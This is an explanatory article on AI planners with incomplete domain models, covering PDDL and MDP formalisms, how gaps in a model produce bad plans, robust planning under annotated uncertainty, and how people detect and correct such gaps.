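# Correcting incomplete AI planners with human knowledge

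## What an AI planner knows and what its model can lack

An AI planner is a program that searches for actions leading from the present situation to a goal. People use planners to route deliveries, schedule telescopes and direct teams of drones. A planner searches within a domain model, a description of the facts that can be true and of what each action requires and changes. If the model omits something that affects the outcome, the planner can return a plan that is correct according to the model but useless or dangerous in practice. Someone nearby often knows what is missing, but getting that knowledge into the planner in time and without doing damage is a research problem of its own.

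### Facts, actions and plans

The simplest form is classical planning, in which every action has exactly one outcome and the starting point is certain. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) defines it in terms of facts. A fact is a statement such as "the parcel is at the depot", and a state is the set of facts true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The planner works out the next state by deleting the facts the action makes false, then adding the ones it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged: s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺. A planning problem consists of the domain model, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts to bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state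 contains every goal fact.

Nothing in this definition refers to the real world. Whether a sequence counts as a plan depends only on what someone wrote down.

The standard notation for a planner's model is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. The original manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the notation as intended to express the "physics" of a domain: what facts there can be, what actions are possible and what they do. The action below, adapted from the online guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, describes driving from one place to another.

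```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (at ?a) (road ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b)
               (increase (total-cost) (distance ?a ?b))))
```

The question marks indicate blanks that the planner fills with places. The driver must be at the first place, and a road must lead from it to the second. Afterwards the driver is at the second place and no longer at the first, and the running cost has grown by the distance. As Haslum and Corrêa (2024) explain in *The Universal PDDL Domain*, the domain holds the types, the predicates (templates for facts, such as "at" and "road") and the actions, while a separate problem file lists the objects (including the places), the initial state and the goal.

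The English words in the action are there for human readers. In PDDL, a predicate's meaning comes only from the actions that use or change it and the places where the initial state lists it as true. A person who reads "road" thinks of potholes, tolls and floods, but the planner uses the predicate only to check whether it can apply `drive` to two named objects.

Two conventions keep such descriptions short. Under the first, the closed-world assumption, the initial state lists only true facts, and the planner treats every other fact as false. If the problem file has no line for a road from the village to the coast, the planner plans as if no such road exists. Under the second, a fact stays the same unless an action's effects mention it. Without these conventions, a modeller would have to list every pair of towns that no road connects, and everything that driving leaves unchanged. But they also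 mean that the planner treats a true fact the modeller forgot to list as false, and a forgotten effect as one that doesn't happen. Ghallab and colleagues provided a switch, `:open-world`, under which an unlisted fact is not necessarily false, but it applies only to facts that the model's predicates can express. If the model has no predicate for flooding, it can't represent "the road is flooded", even as unknown.

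### Chance and reward

Many actions have more than one possible outcome, and planners commonly handle them with a Markov decision process (MDP). *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021), which tested whether people could correct a planner for surveillance drones, gives the usual definition. An MDP has states and actions, as before, plus the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Because outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough, so the planner looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach.

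The return of one run is the sum of its discounted rewards, which Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, write in a form equivalent to this:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to G. The expected return is the average of G over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

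Suppose a delivery earns 20, with no discounting. The short road costs 5 and gets the van through nine times in ten, so its expected return is 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13. The long road costs 8 and never fails, so its return is 20 − 8 = 12. A planner that maximises expected return therefore chooses the short road.

The probabilities in an MDP cover only the outcomes that someone has listed, so they do not make up for an incomplete model. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that the standard framework assumes the decision maker knows every state and every action. Their examples of people who lack this knowledge are an insurance buyer who has never thought of some of the things that can go wrong and a new video game player who does not know all the moves.

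### What can be missing

A model is incomplete if it lacks something that matters to the outcome. The table shows the main kinds of gap, mostly with examples from the driving model above. A state variable is a feature of the world that the model can represent, such as the driver's position. Planning papers often call it a "fluent".

| Missing from the model | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| State variable | Roads in the valley flood, and the model has no predicate for a flooded road. |
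| Precondition | The model records how much fuel the van has, but `drive` does not require any. |
| Effect | Moving a briefcase also moves the paycheck inside it, but the model moves only the briefcase. |
| Action | A ferry crosses the estuary, and the model's only way to travel is to drive. |
| Object | A bridge opened last month, and the problem file does not list it. |
| Cost or reward | One road charges a toll, and the model counts only distance. |

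Some gaps take much more work to fix than others. A missing object can be added to the problem file without changing the domain. The missing fuel precondition takes one extra line, using terms already defined in the model. Representing the flood requires a new predicate, a change to every action that a flood affects, and a way to find out which roads are under water today.

Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states less of a problem than unknown actions. When a known action leads to a new state, the decision maker sees that state and can learn about it by standard methods. Taking known actions doesn't reveal unknown ones, just as driving doesn't reveal that there is a ferry. Their framework adds an "explore" action that may reveal new actions. They prove that if the chance of discovery is too low, no method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, however long it runs.

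That ranking holds for states that look new on arrival. A missing variable instead makes two different situations look the same. The driving model treats a dry road and a flooded one as a single state, so when the van gets through on Monday but not on Tuesday, nothing in the model accounts for the difference. Innes and Lascarides address this case and assume that an agent cannot observe a variable it is unaware of. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) contrasts missing variables with missing actions. An agent that learns the ferry exists can infer that it has never taken the ferry, but when it discovers a new variable, that variable's past values stay hidden. For example, a year of delivery records does not show which of the failed trips met a flood.

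### Why nobody can write the complete model

A careful engineer could add the flood, the fuel, the toll and the ferry, and the model would still be incomplete. John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with a rowboat. Rowing across a river requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. The modeller can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another.

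McCarthy's second illustration is the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. An obstinate solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out, and then proposes using a helicopter. When told the proper answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's description mentions none of these ways to cross or obstacles, and there is no limit to how many more of each someone could propose.

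McCarthy's remedy was to write the rule with an exception: a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If no leak follows from them, the boat is usable. If someone later adds "the boat has a leak", the reasoner withdraws that conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where an extra premise never cancels a proof. McCarthy treated the convention that nothing else exists as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but only as a hypothesis on a real river bank, where a cautious program might look for further facts before acting. A classical planner under the closed-world assumption applies the convention as a rule even in real situations.

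McCarthy also considered the reply that probabilities could handle such cases, since bridges and sea monsters are improbable. He rejected it because people form the normal picture first, and usually never set up the range of possibilities needed to give a sea monster a probability. Probabilities can still help, because a modeller can combine every unlisted mishap into one number, as the delivery example did by letting the short road fail one time in ten. That number can be right on average, but the planner can't use it to work out which days the road will fail or what would help.

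The PDDL committee's manual includes a flag that lets a planner use an action only inside certain larger procedures. Ghallab and colleagues say the flag is for cases where "we do not really know all the preconditions".

### An unknown value and a missing variable

Planning researchers have long used partially observable MDPs to handle hidden facts. The planner cannot see the whole state, so it keeps a probability for each state it might be in and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) describes the approach as finding good strategies "given a complete model of the environment". The model must therefore include every variable, even those whose values the planner doesn't know, so the method doesn't solve the problem of missing variables.

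Innes and Lascarides give a medical example of the difference. An agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait whose carriers suffer harmful side effects. If the model had included the trait with its value unknown, the agent could have weighed the odds that the patient carried it or ordered a test. Without a variable for the trait, the agent can do neither, and more evidence about the variables it does have will not add the missing one.

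A designer could try to cover such cases in advance by giving the model an unlimited supply of unnamed hidden states. Innes and Lascarides object that this does not deal with unforeseen actions. They also object that an unnamed state corresponds to nothing a person would recognise, so the agent cannot use it to explain a decision or ask an expert about it. The second objection is serious when a person has to correct the model, because the person and the planner need some term in common.

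### Robustness, resilience and the time of knowing

Engineers often confuse robustness with resilience. Woods (2015) sorted the technical uses of "resilience" into four groups, one of which treats it as a synonym for robustness. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, defines a robust system as one that withstands bounded, expected kinds of disturbance without changing its structure, and a resilient system as one that changes to overcome disturbances nobody modelled. *Resilient Control* (2020) describes robust systems as "hard to break" and resilient ones as "easy to fix". A delivery schedule with an hour to spare is robust against traffic. But if the valley floods and the planner's model doesn't include floods, the spare hour may not help, and resilience depends on how quickly someone can get a sensible new plan out of the system.

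A designer needs both robustness and a way to recover. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (2022) assigns frequent disturbances to robust design and rare ones to recovery mechanisms, because guarding a system in advance against every possible event is too expensive or impossible.

Singh and colleagues define a planner's resilience as its ability to recover after something unforeseen or harmful has happened, and they formalize this with two MDPs. The first is the planner's own model, which it uses to compute its policy. The second describes the environment where the policy will run. It has all the states and actions of the first, and possibly more, and the policy's true value is its expected return there. Suppose that on market days the van gets through on the short road only half the time. The planner's model has no market days, so it still calculates a return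 of 13 for the short road. The true figure is 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5, well below the long road's 12. The two MDPs must resemble each other for this approach to work, and Singh and colleagues concede that nobody could plan for a factory with a model of a shipping port.

Singh and colleagues use "resilience" more loosely than Prorok and colleagues, who tie it to a transformation of the system. In Singh and colleagues' setting, the action descriptions stay the same, and a person brings about the recovery by changing the planner's goals.

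The person correcting a planner has knowledge that the model's builders did not have or did not write down. Design-time knowledge is what experts put into the model before anyone uses it. Run-time knowledge arrives while the system is working. Singh and colleagues imagine drones searching for lost hikers near a small airport, where arriving and departing aircraft make some areas no-fly zones. The operator knows about no-fly zones, but the planner's model has no such concept. The operator is also short of time and probably cannot write PDDL, so they judge that editing action definitions on the spot would be difficult and error-prone. They prefer to add conditions on the plan in linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements that something hold always or at some time. An operator can add run-time knowledge only if the builders designed the planner to accept it. *Grand Challenges in Resilience*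 (2019) distinguishes resilience by design from resilience by reaction, and adds that designers can build in the ability to react.

The airport example also shows the order of the steps. First, someone has to find the gap by noticing that a planned flight crosses the approach to the runway. Next, someone decides whether to add a variable for closed airspace to the model, bar today's plan from certain map cells, or put a heavy penalty on flying through them. The operator then supplies the details, such as which cells are closed and until what hour, and a person or a program translates them into the planner's notation. Before any drone takes off, someone checks that the new plan avoids those cells and still covers the ground where the hikers may be. If it doesn't, the work returns to an earlier step, which delays the search.

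## How a gap in the model becomes a bad plan

A planner tests candidate plans only against its model, so a plan that would work in the world and a plan that works only in the model both pass. If the second scores better on the planner's objective, the planner returns it.

### A shortcut that exists only in the model

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot that collects an object from a 3D printer and delivers it to a worker. If the object is still hot, the robot should first apply a coolant, which cools the object and makes it wet. In the complete model, the states go from {hot} to {wet} to {wet, delivered}.

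The robot's model has no predicate for heat. The initial state is therefore empty, and the coolant's only effect is to make the object wet. The model doesn't require an object to be wet for delivery, so `deliver` alone reaches the goal in one action instead of the two needed to cool the object and then deliver it. The planner returns the shorter plan, and the robot hands the worker a hot object.

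The search worked correctly, but the model was missing a predicate. This removed a precondition from `deliver`, which made the short plan legal, and an effect from `apply_coolant`, which made the coolant look pointless. Because the planner was minimising cost, it chose the short plan and skipped the coolant.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that if a predicate is missing from the whole model and the goal doesn't mention it, every plan that works in the complete model still works in the incomplete one, along with some that should not. The planner's best plan therefore never has a higher cost than the true best plan, and whenever its cost is lower, it fails in the complete model. Safeguards require extra actions, so a planner that minimises cost will drop any safeguard whose purpose the model omits.

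The robot also has no reason to suspect a gap. Its model gives hot and cold objects the same initial state, so it makes the same plan for both. If it watches a person do the job properly, it sees the person wet the object for no apparent reason. Sharma and colleagues use such seemingly pointless steps as evidence for repairing the model. Halpern and colleagues exclude this kind of agent at the start of their analysis, because an agent unaware that it is missing actions plans without them.

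Sharma and colleagues deleted one to three predicates at a time from two benchmark domains, one about rovers and one about gold mining, and ran an ordinary planner on the 14 resulting incomplete models. In 134 test cases, none of its plans worked in the complete model. This was partly because each deleted predicate was something that one action produces and another requires, and deleting predicates that seldom matter would have done less harm. For example, a rover must calibrate its camera before taking a picture, and a planner whose model lacks "calibrated" will skip that step.

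### Four outcomes

Sometimes an action in the plan fails. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose model represents a heavy object as light. The plan is for the arm to lift the object over an obstacle, but the joints reach their torque limits on the way up and the arm gets stuck.

An action can also do everything the model predicts and still cause harm that the model does not represent, as with the hot object. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians, which is optimal if only travel time counts. It also cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around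 the house. These failures are harder to notice than a stuck arm because the machines carry on with their tasks as planned. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that designers typically find such side effects difficult to identify in advance.

In other cases nothing breaks and nobody is hurt, but the model ranked a better plan below the chosen one. Examples are the delivery van that takes the short road on market days and the fog scenario below.

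Finally, the planner may find no plan although one exists, because the model lacks an action, an object or a useful effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were programmed not to hit obstacles, but their programming didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. The developers added this later.

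*EvoPlan* (2026) reports an experiment in which Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, attempted 134 simulated household tasks. It solved all 59 whose goals used predicates in the action model, but none of the other 75, which required something to be clean, cool or hot, because the model lacked the predicates in those goals. With a map between predicates added, EvoPlan's own planner solved 98.5% of the same tasks, so nearly all of them were solvable.

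### The base model and the augmented model

Of the two MDPs in their definition of resilience, Singh and colleagues call the planner's own the base model, Π = (S, A, P, R, γ), and the environment's the augmented model, Π′ = (S′, A′, P′, R′, γ′). The letters stand for states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor. With an initial state I and an objective O, the whole problem is (Π, Π′, I, O). The planner computes a policy π from Π alone, but the policy's score is the expected value of

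Σₜ γ′ᵗ R′(s′ₜ, a′ₜ, s′ₜ₊₁)

Everything in this sum comes from the augmented model, which the planner does not have.

In these symbols, the assumption that the environment has all the planner's states and actions becomes S ⊆ S′ and A ⊆ A′. The assumption about actions ensures that the environment contains every action the policy might choose. If a state is a set of true facts, S ⊆ S′ means that the base states are the augmented states in which none of the extra facts holds. For example, a model without fog describes a world where the air is always clear. Its policy has no entry for a foggy state, so the system has to ignore the fog and act as if the state were clear, as the printer robot did with heat.

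Neither assumption restricts P′ or R′, so the general problem has no solution. Two missions can share the same base model even though fog covers the north of the map in one and the south in the other. The planner receives the same input both times and returns the same policy, although the best policies differ. Singh and colleagues say such a planner could find a correct solution "only by coincidence". A better algorithm would not help, because the input doesn't distinguish the two missions.

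*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of models for household robots. The true model has the same actions as the robot's model but may have extra objects, predicates and effects. The goal can also involve something missing from the robot's model, as when someone asks for a heated burger and the model has no predicate for "hot". These robots therefore usually start with no plan, whereas Singh and colleagues' drones start with a plan that may be poor.

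A base-model plan can still do well when the two models are close. Singh and colleagues say that it may earn high rewards if the probabilities and rewards "change only slightly". A result called the simulation lemma puts numbers on this, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the tightest form of it. They take two MDPs with the same states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of one step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, adding up the absolute differences. The value of any policy then differs between the two models by at most

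1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

A policy that is optimal in the wrong model loses at most twice this amount in the right one. With γ at 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02), the loss is at most 1.65. If it misplaces half (ε_T = 1), the bound exceeds 10, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

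The lemma requires both models to have the same states, so it doesn't directly cover a missing variable. It also assumes the worst case, where the largest error could occur at every step. But a large error does no harm if the best plan still ranks first. For instance, if the model omitted a toll of 5 on every route, all the planner's cost estimates would be wrong, but its choice of route would be no worse.

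### Fog over two cells

In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, drones had to photograph vessels at sea and visit several friendly assets on a grid map. An intelligence update reported fog in cells (4,2) and (5,2), where a photograph was unlikely to succeed. The planner's model had no way to represent fog, and every photograph in it succeeded.

To score the plans, Singh and colleagues built an augmented model in which a photograph adds 20 points and each action subtracts 1. They assumed that a photograph taken in fog succeeds half the time, so its expected value is 10. In the table, c is the number of actions in the plan to take the photograph in fog, and k is the number of extra actions needed to reach a clear cell.

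| Plan | Value in the base model | Value in the augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph from the fog | 20 − c | 10 − c |
| Detour to a clear cell | 20 − c − k | 20 − c − k |

In the augmented model, the detour is better whenever k is less than 10. In the base model, the detour only loses points, so the planner chooses the fogged cell even if a clear one is one action further away. If k is 3, that choice scores 7 points less than the detour. If k is above 10, the planner chooses correctly but still overestimates the plan's value by 10.

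On the actual map, the drone could easily photograph its target from (4,1), one cell from an asset it had to visit anyway. The baseline plan had an expected return of 72, compared with 83 for the best possible plan.

The threshold of ten actions depends on the 50% figure, which Singh and colleagues used for any uncertainty that the update did not quantify. "Unlikely" suggests a lower probability. At 10%, the fog would be as bad as 18 extra actions, so a detour of up to 17 would be worthwhile. The calculation also allows for only one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, the drone would need two on average, and the fog would add only one action. But any operator would know that fog that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next.

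Because this fog stays in known cells, a modeller could have described it without a fog variable by giving photographs from (4,2) and (5,2) a 50% chance of success. That change corresponds to an ε_T of 1, which is large enough to make the simulation lemma's guarantee empty, even though the real loss is at most 10 per photograph. Singh and colleagues had people place conditions on the plan instead of changing the model.

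### Why more computing time does not help

Once a classical planner has proved that its plan is optimal in the model, searching longer won't change the result. The printer robot's plan is only one action long, so the planner can't find a shorter one.

Longer search can make plans worse. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that use learned world models, which are neural networks trained to predict the results of actions. On one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores and used them to guide the next round. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted scores kept improving. Some sequences score well only because the model is wrong about them, and a longer search can find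 more of them.

The effect isn't universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and in the other six, it failed on 8% or less. These models make wrong predictions rather than lacking a named predicate, but the planner still favors plans that exploit the errors, as the printer robot's planner did with the missing precondition.

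More computing helps when the model is right but the search has missed a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated search failures from model failures by having the model score a solution already known to work. In 17 of 20 failures on a block-pushing task, the model rated that solution above every candidate recorded from the search, so the search was at fault. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model never rated the known solution above the planner's own candidates, so the model was at fault.

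Jia and colleagues explain the second case by the "optimizer's curse". Suppose that N candidates are about equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest score is then too high by about σ√(2 ln N), or 4.3σ for 9,000 candidates. Real planners adapt their samples as they go, so Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a prediction to test. When they made the search four times larger, real outcomes improved only where search had been the problem.

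*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines a model's error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach within a given computing budget using only that model, and counts any failures above that rate as search error. The definition excludes planners that use a simulator or a second model, because these add knowledge that the first model lacks. It would exclude a planner that takes advice from a person for the same reason.

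An agent can gain new information by trying things out, but it may not gain enough. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that knows exactly one better action exists and what reward it would bring, but not what the action is. If the agent hasn't found the action yet, its chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)². The chance that it still hasn't found the action after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 75% after one attempt, about 55% after ten, and always above 50%.

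### Why replanning with the same model does not help

Many systems make a new plan when an action fails. This works well when the failure was bad luck, because the new plan starts from the current state. But *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that revising the actions may be insufficient "if the planning model does not describe the situation". Suppose the drone fails to get a photograph in fog and replans. In its model, the next photograph is certain to succeed, so as long as the target stays in view, the plan it ranks best is to try again from the same cell.

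Something has to change between one plan and the next, and CMAX, a method from Vemula and colleagues, changes the model's costs but not its predictions. Whenever an action's result differs from the prediction, CMAX raises the cost of taking that action in that state to the total number of states, as much as a path through every state could cost. After the arm failed to lift the heavy object, the planner found a route behind the obstacle instead of over it. The arm took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object.

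The proof that a robot using CMAX will reach its goal assumes that some route always avoids every action the model is known to mispredict. *CMAX++* (2020) describes a case where that assumption fails. A robot driving laps enters an icy patch where every action makes it skid. CMAX raises the cost of every action it tries there, and on later laps the robot can't find a path.

CMAX also requires the robot to observe a result that differs from its model's prediction. When the printer robot hands over a hot object, its model predicts "delivered" and the robot observes "delivered", so nothing prompts it to replan.

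## Planning around suspected gaps, noticing the others and asking for help

A designer who can't complete a model often knows roughly where the gaps are. For example, the manual may not specify whether a robot can lift heavy loads, or nobody may remember whether customers refuse unsealed parcels. A planner can use these doubts if someone writes them down.

### Writing down the doubts

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let a modeller annotate an action with facts it might require, make true or make false. The modeller can estimate the probability that each annotation is right, and the default is one half. In their example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that would let it pick up only light balls, so the modeller lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of `pick-up`.

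Each annotation is either right or wrong, so K annotations define 2^K complete candidate models. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal:

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every candidate Dᵢ in which π succeeds

Nguyen and colleagues treat the annotations as independent, so a candidate's probability is the product of one factor per annotation. The factor is the annotation's weight w if the annotation is right in that candidate, and 1 − w if it is wrong.

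Suppose a depot has to get a parcel to a customer, and the modeller has three doubts:

- `deliver` may require the parcel to be sealed.
- `load` may require the van to be empty.
- `load` may break the seal.

Every weight is one half, so the eight candidates are equally likely. The van is empty, the parcel is unsealed, and staff can seal it only at the packing bench, before loading. Plan A loads the parcel and delivers it, while Plan B seals it first. The van is already empty, so the doubt about it affects neither plan, and each row of the table covers two candidates.

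| Delivery needs a seal | Loading breaks the seal | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Yes | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |

Plan A has a robustness of 0.5 and plan B 0.75. A planner that ignored the annotations and minimised the number of actions would choose plan A. If the modeller were 90% sure that delivery needs a seal, robustness would fall to 0.1 for plan A and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for plan B.

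These probabilities describe ignorance about a fixed fact, although they look like those of an MDP, which describe random outcomes. *Planning in Incomplete Domains* (Robertson, 2012) gives the example of a printer component whose manufacturer never said whether A4 paper jams it. Either every A4 sheet jams it or none does, so trying again is useless, as it was for the drone in the fog. A robust plan needs a different way of doing the job.

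A backup action helps only if the plan can continue after the original action fails. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that an action whose preconditions don't hold leaves the state unchanged, so a second robot can step in when the first fails to lift a container. This assumption is optimistic, because the first robot could also fail by dropping the container, which would leave the second in a state that the model did not predict.

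### What robustness costs to compute

To find robust plans with existing software, Nguyen and colleagues translate each annotation into a hidden fact that records whether the annotation is right. The fact's value never changes during the plan, but the planner doesn't know it. The researchers then rewrite every action as a set of conditional effects, one for each way its annotations could be right or wrong. If `pick-up` might need a light ball and might also make the ball dirty, it gets four conditional effects.

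The initial state becomes a probability distribution over all 2^K settings of the hidden facts. A conformant probabilistic planner then searches for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without observing anything along the way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a plan has robustness of at least ρ exactly when its translation reaches the goal with probability of at least ρ.

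The translation grows quickly with the number of annotations, since an action with ten needs 1,024 conditional effects. Nguyen and colleagues prove that even calculating the robustness of a finished plan is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of sharing a fault that left them unable to lift heavy loads. Using robots from k manufacturers therefore gave a plan a robustness, or probability of success, of 1 − 0.7ᵏ. With five manufacturers available, the planner took 246 seconds to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3. For 0.4, it took 551 seconds to find a 66-action plan that used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). The researchers attribute the extra actions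 to a simplification in the planner's search. No plan could reach 0.9, because even five manufacturers give only 0.83.

In a second test, satellites had to take pictures through lenses made of materials that might be defective. With five materials and a required robustness of 0.6, the planner found a plan in 217 seconds. When the required robustness was 0.7, it found no plan within 15 minutes, although one with a robustness of 0.7075 existed.

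Both tests had built-in backups. In the 2011 version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues also added annotations at random to four benchmark domains, where the planner had fewer chances to make a plan safer and often had trouble reaching the required level in time. In *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) say the translation seems limited to small problems, and they present PISA, a planner that handles much larger ones.

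### Explaining failures and learning from them

Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, use the same kinds of annotation, but their planner, DeFault, tracks why each plan might fail. It builds a plan forwards and records the conditions under which each fact and action would fail. For the parcel, it would record "delivery needs a seal" for plan A and "delivery needs a seal and loading breaks it" for plan B.

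DeFault uses these explanations to steer its search towards plans with fewer ways to fail. It can count every candidate model in which a plan fails, or only the minimal explanations. It starts with explanations that have a single cause, because a single cause usually makes a plan fail in more candidate models than a pair of causes that must occur together. Counting minimal explanations is rougher but takes much less computation.

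Weber and Bryce tested DeFault on four domains (chemical pathways, bridges, a modular printer and a bartering game), with up to 10,000 annotations per problem and a 20-minute limit. A version that ignored the annotations solved 1,751 problems, and one that counted single-cause explanations solved 1,075. Compared with the first version's plans, the second's succeeded in more candidates 629 times and in fewer 155 times. A general conformant probabilistic planner, given translated versions of the problems, solved only 232. Reasoning about the gaps therefore usually gave better plans, but it left hundreds of problems unsolved that the version ignoring the annotations could solve.

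DeFault counts a plan as failed as soon as any action in it fails. Nguyen and colleagues object that this rule ignores the value of backups. In their container test, a second robot would make no difference under DeFault's rule, because the plan would already count as failed once the first robot failed.

Goalie, the agent that Weber and Bryce built around DeFault, learns about the annotations by acting. It compares the state before and after each action. If the state changes, the action worked, so any possible precondition that did not hold at the time was not a real one. Goalie can also confirm a possible effect that appears, and rule out one that should have been visible but isn't. In the parcel example, if Goalie seals and loads the parcel and the seal is still intact, it can rule out the possible deletion, and plan B becomes certain to succeed.

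If nothing visibly changes after an action, Goalie can conclude less. Either the action failed because a possible precondition was real and unmet, or it worked but had no visible effect. Goalie continues until it can prove that the plan has failed or that the next action will fail, then makes a new plan using what it has learned.

Goalie generally needed fewer actions on longer tasks and replanned less often when its plans took the gaps into account than when they ignored them. However, it could also take up to ten times as long on the harder problems. Goalie has no one to ask, so it can learn only by trying actions that might fail. That works in a bartering game, but a drone shouldn't find out this way whether a runway is in use.

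### Gaps that nobody suspected

A plan with a robustness of 1 succeeds in every candidate model. This guarantees success only if the real world matches one of those models, which Nguyen and colleagues assume. If a modeller does not list a fact as a possible precondition or effect of an action, the planner treats the fact as unrelated to the action.

Suppose the valley on the parcel's route floods one day in five, independently of the seal, and a flood always stops the van. Plan B's real chance of success is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If nobody has annotated the model for floods, the planner still scores the plan at 0.75 and cannot detect the overestimate.

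Nguyen and colleagues point out that their annotations let a cautious modeller treat every fact as possibly relevant to every action unless someone has ruled it out. In a model with ten actions and twenty facts, this could require up to 600 annotations, since each fact could be a precondition, an added effect or a deleted effect of each action, and produce 2^600 candidates. This approach still wouldn't help the printer robot, because its model has no predicate for heat to put in an annotation.

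In their tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015) introduce planning with incomplete models using the familiar distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Annotations deal with the known unknowns, but handling the unknown unknowns requires someone or something to notice that the model is wrong.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

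The most direct check is execution monitoring, which compares the effects a model predicts with those the system observes. Goalie does this after every action. In a deterministic model, one clear mismatch proves that something is wrong with the model, the observation or the execution, but in a probabilistic model it may be bad luck. If a photograph should succeed 95% of the time, a single failure is weak evidence of a gap. Three failures in a row would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening if the model were right and the failures independent.

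A monitor can also identify the wrong cause of a failure. Suppose a flood stops the van while it is carrying an unsealed parcel. Under Goalie's rules, either delivery needs a seal or the delivery succeeded without being observed. Goalie cannot infer a flood, because no annotation covers one, so it may go back and seal the parcel.

Monitoring also misses harm in anything the model does not track, such as the burn from the printer robot's hot object. Better sensors would fix this only if someone also connected their readings to something the monitor checks. Even when monitoring finds a mismatch, it does so after the action, which may be too late.

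Failure to find a plan gives an earlier warning, before the system acts. It can reveal a missing action, object or useful effect, as when the household planner found no way to make things clean or hot. Kambhampati and Talamadupula's tutorial covers research on "excuses", in which a planner that has found no plan works out what change to the task would make it solvable. For example, "I could deliver the parcel if there were a road to the coast" could prompt someone who knows about a ferry to tell the planner about it.

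But the goal may really be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time. In Weber and Bryce's tests, the careful version of DeFault failed to solve at least 676 problems for which the careless version found plans, so those failures did not show that an action was missing. A missing precondition never triggers this warning, because it only makes plans easier to find.

A person who reads the plan before it runs can catch a missing precondition or harm that the model does not track. The operator in the airport example can see that a flight path crosses the approach to a runway even if the model has no variable for closed airspace. This check covers the gaps that monitoring and failed searches miss, if the reader has the relevant knowledge and enough time.

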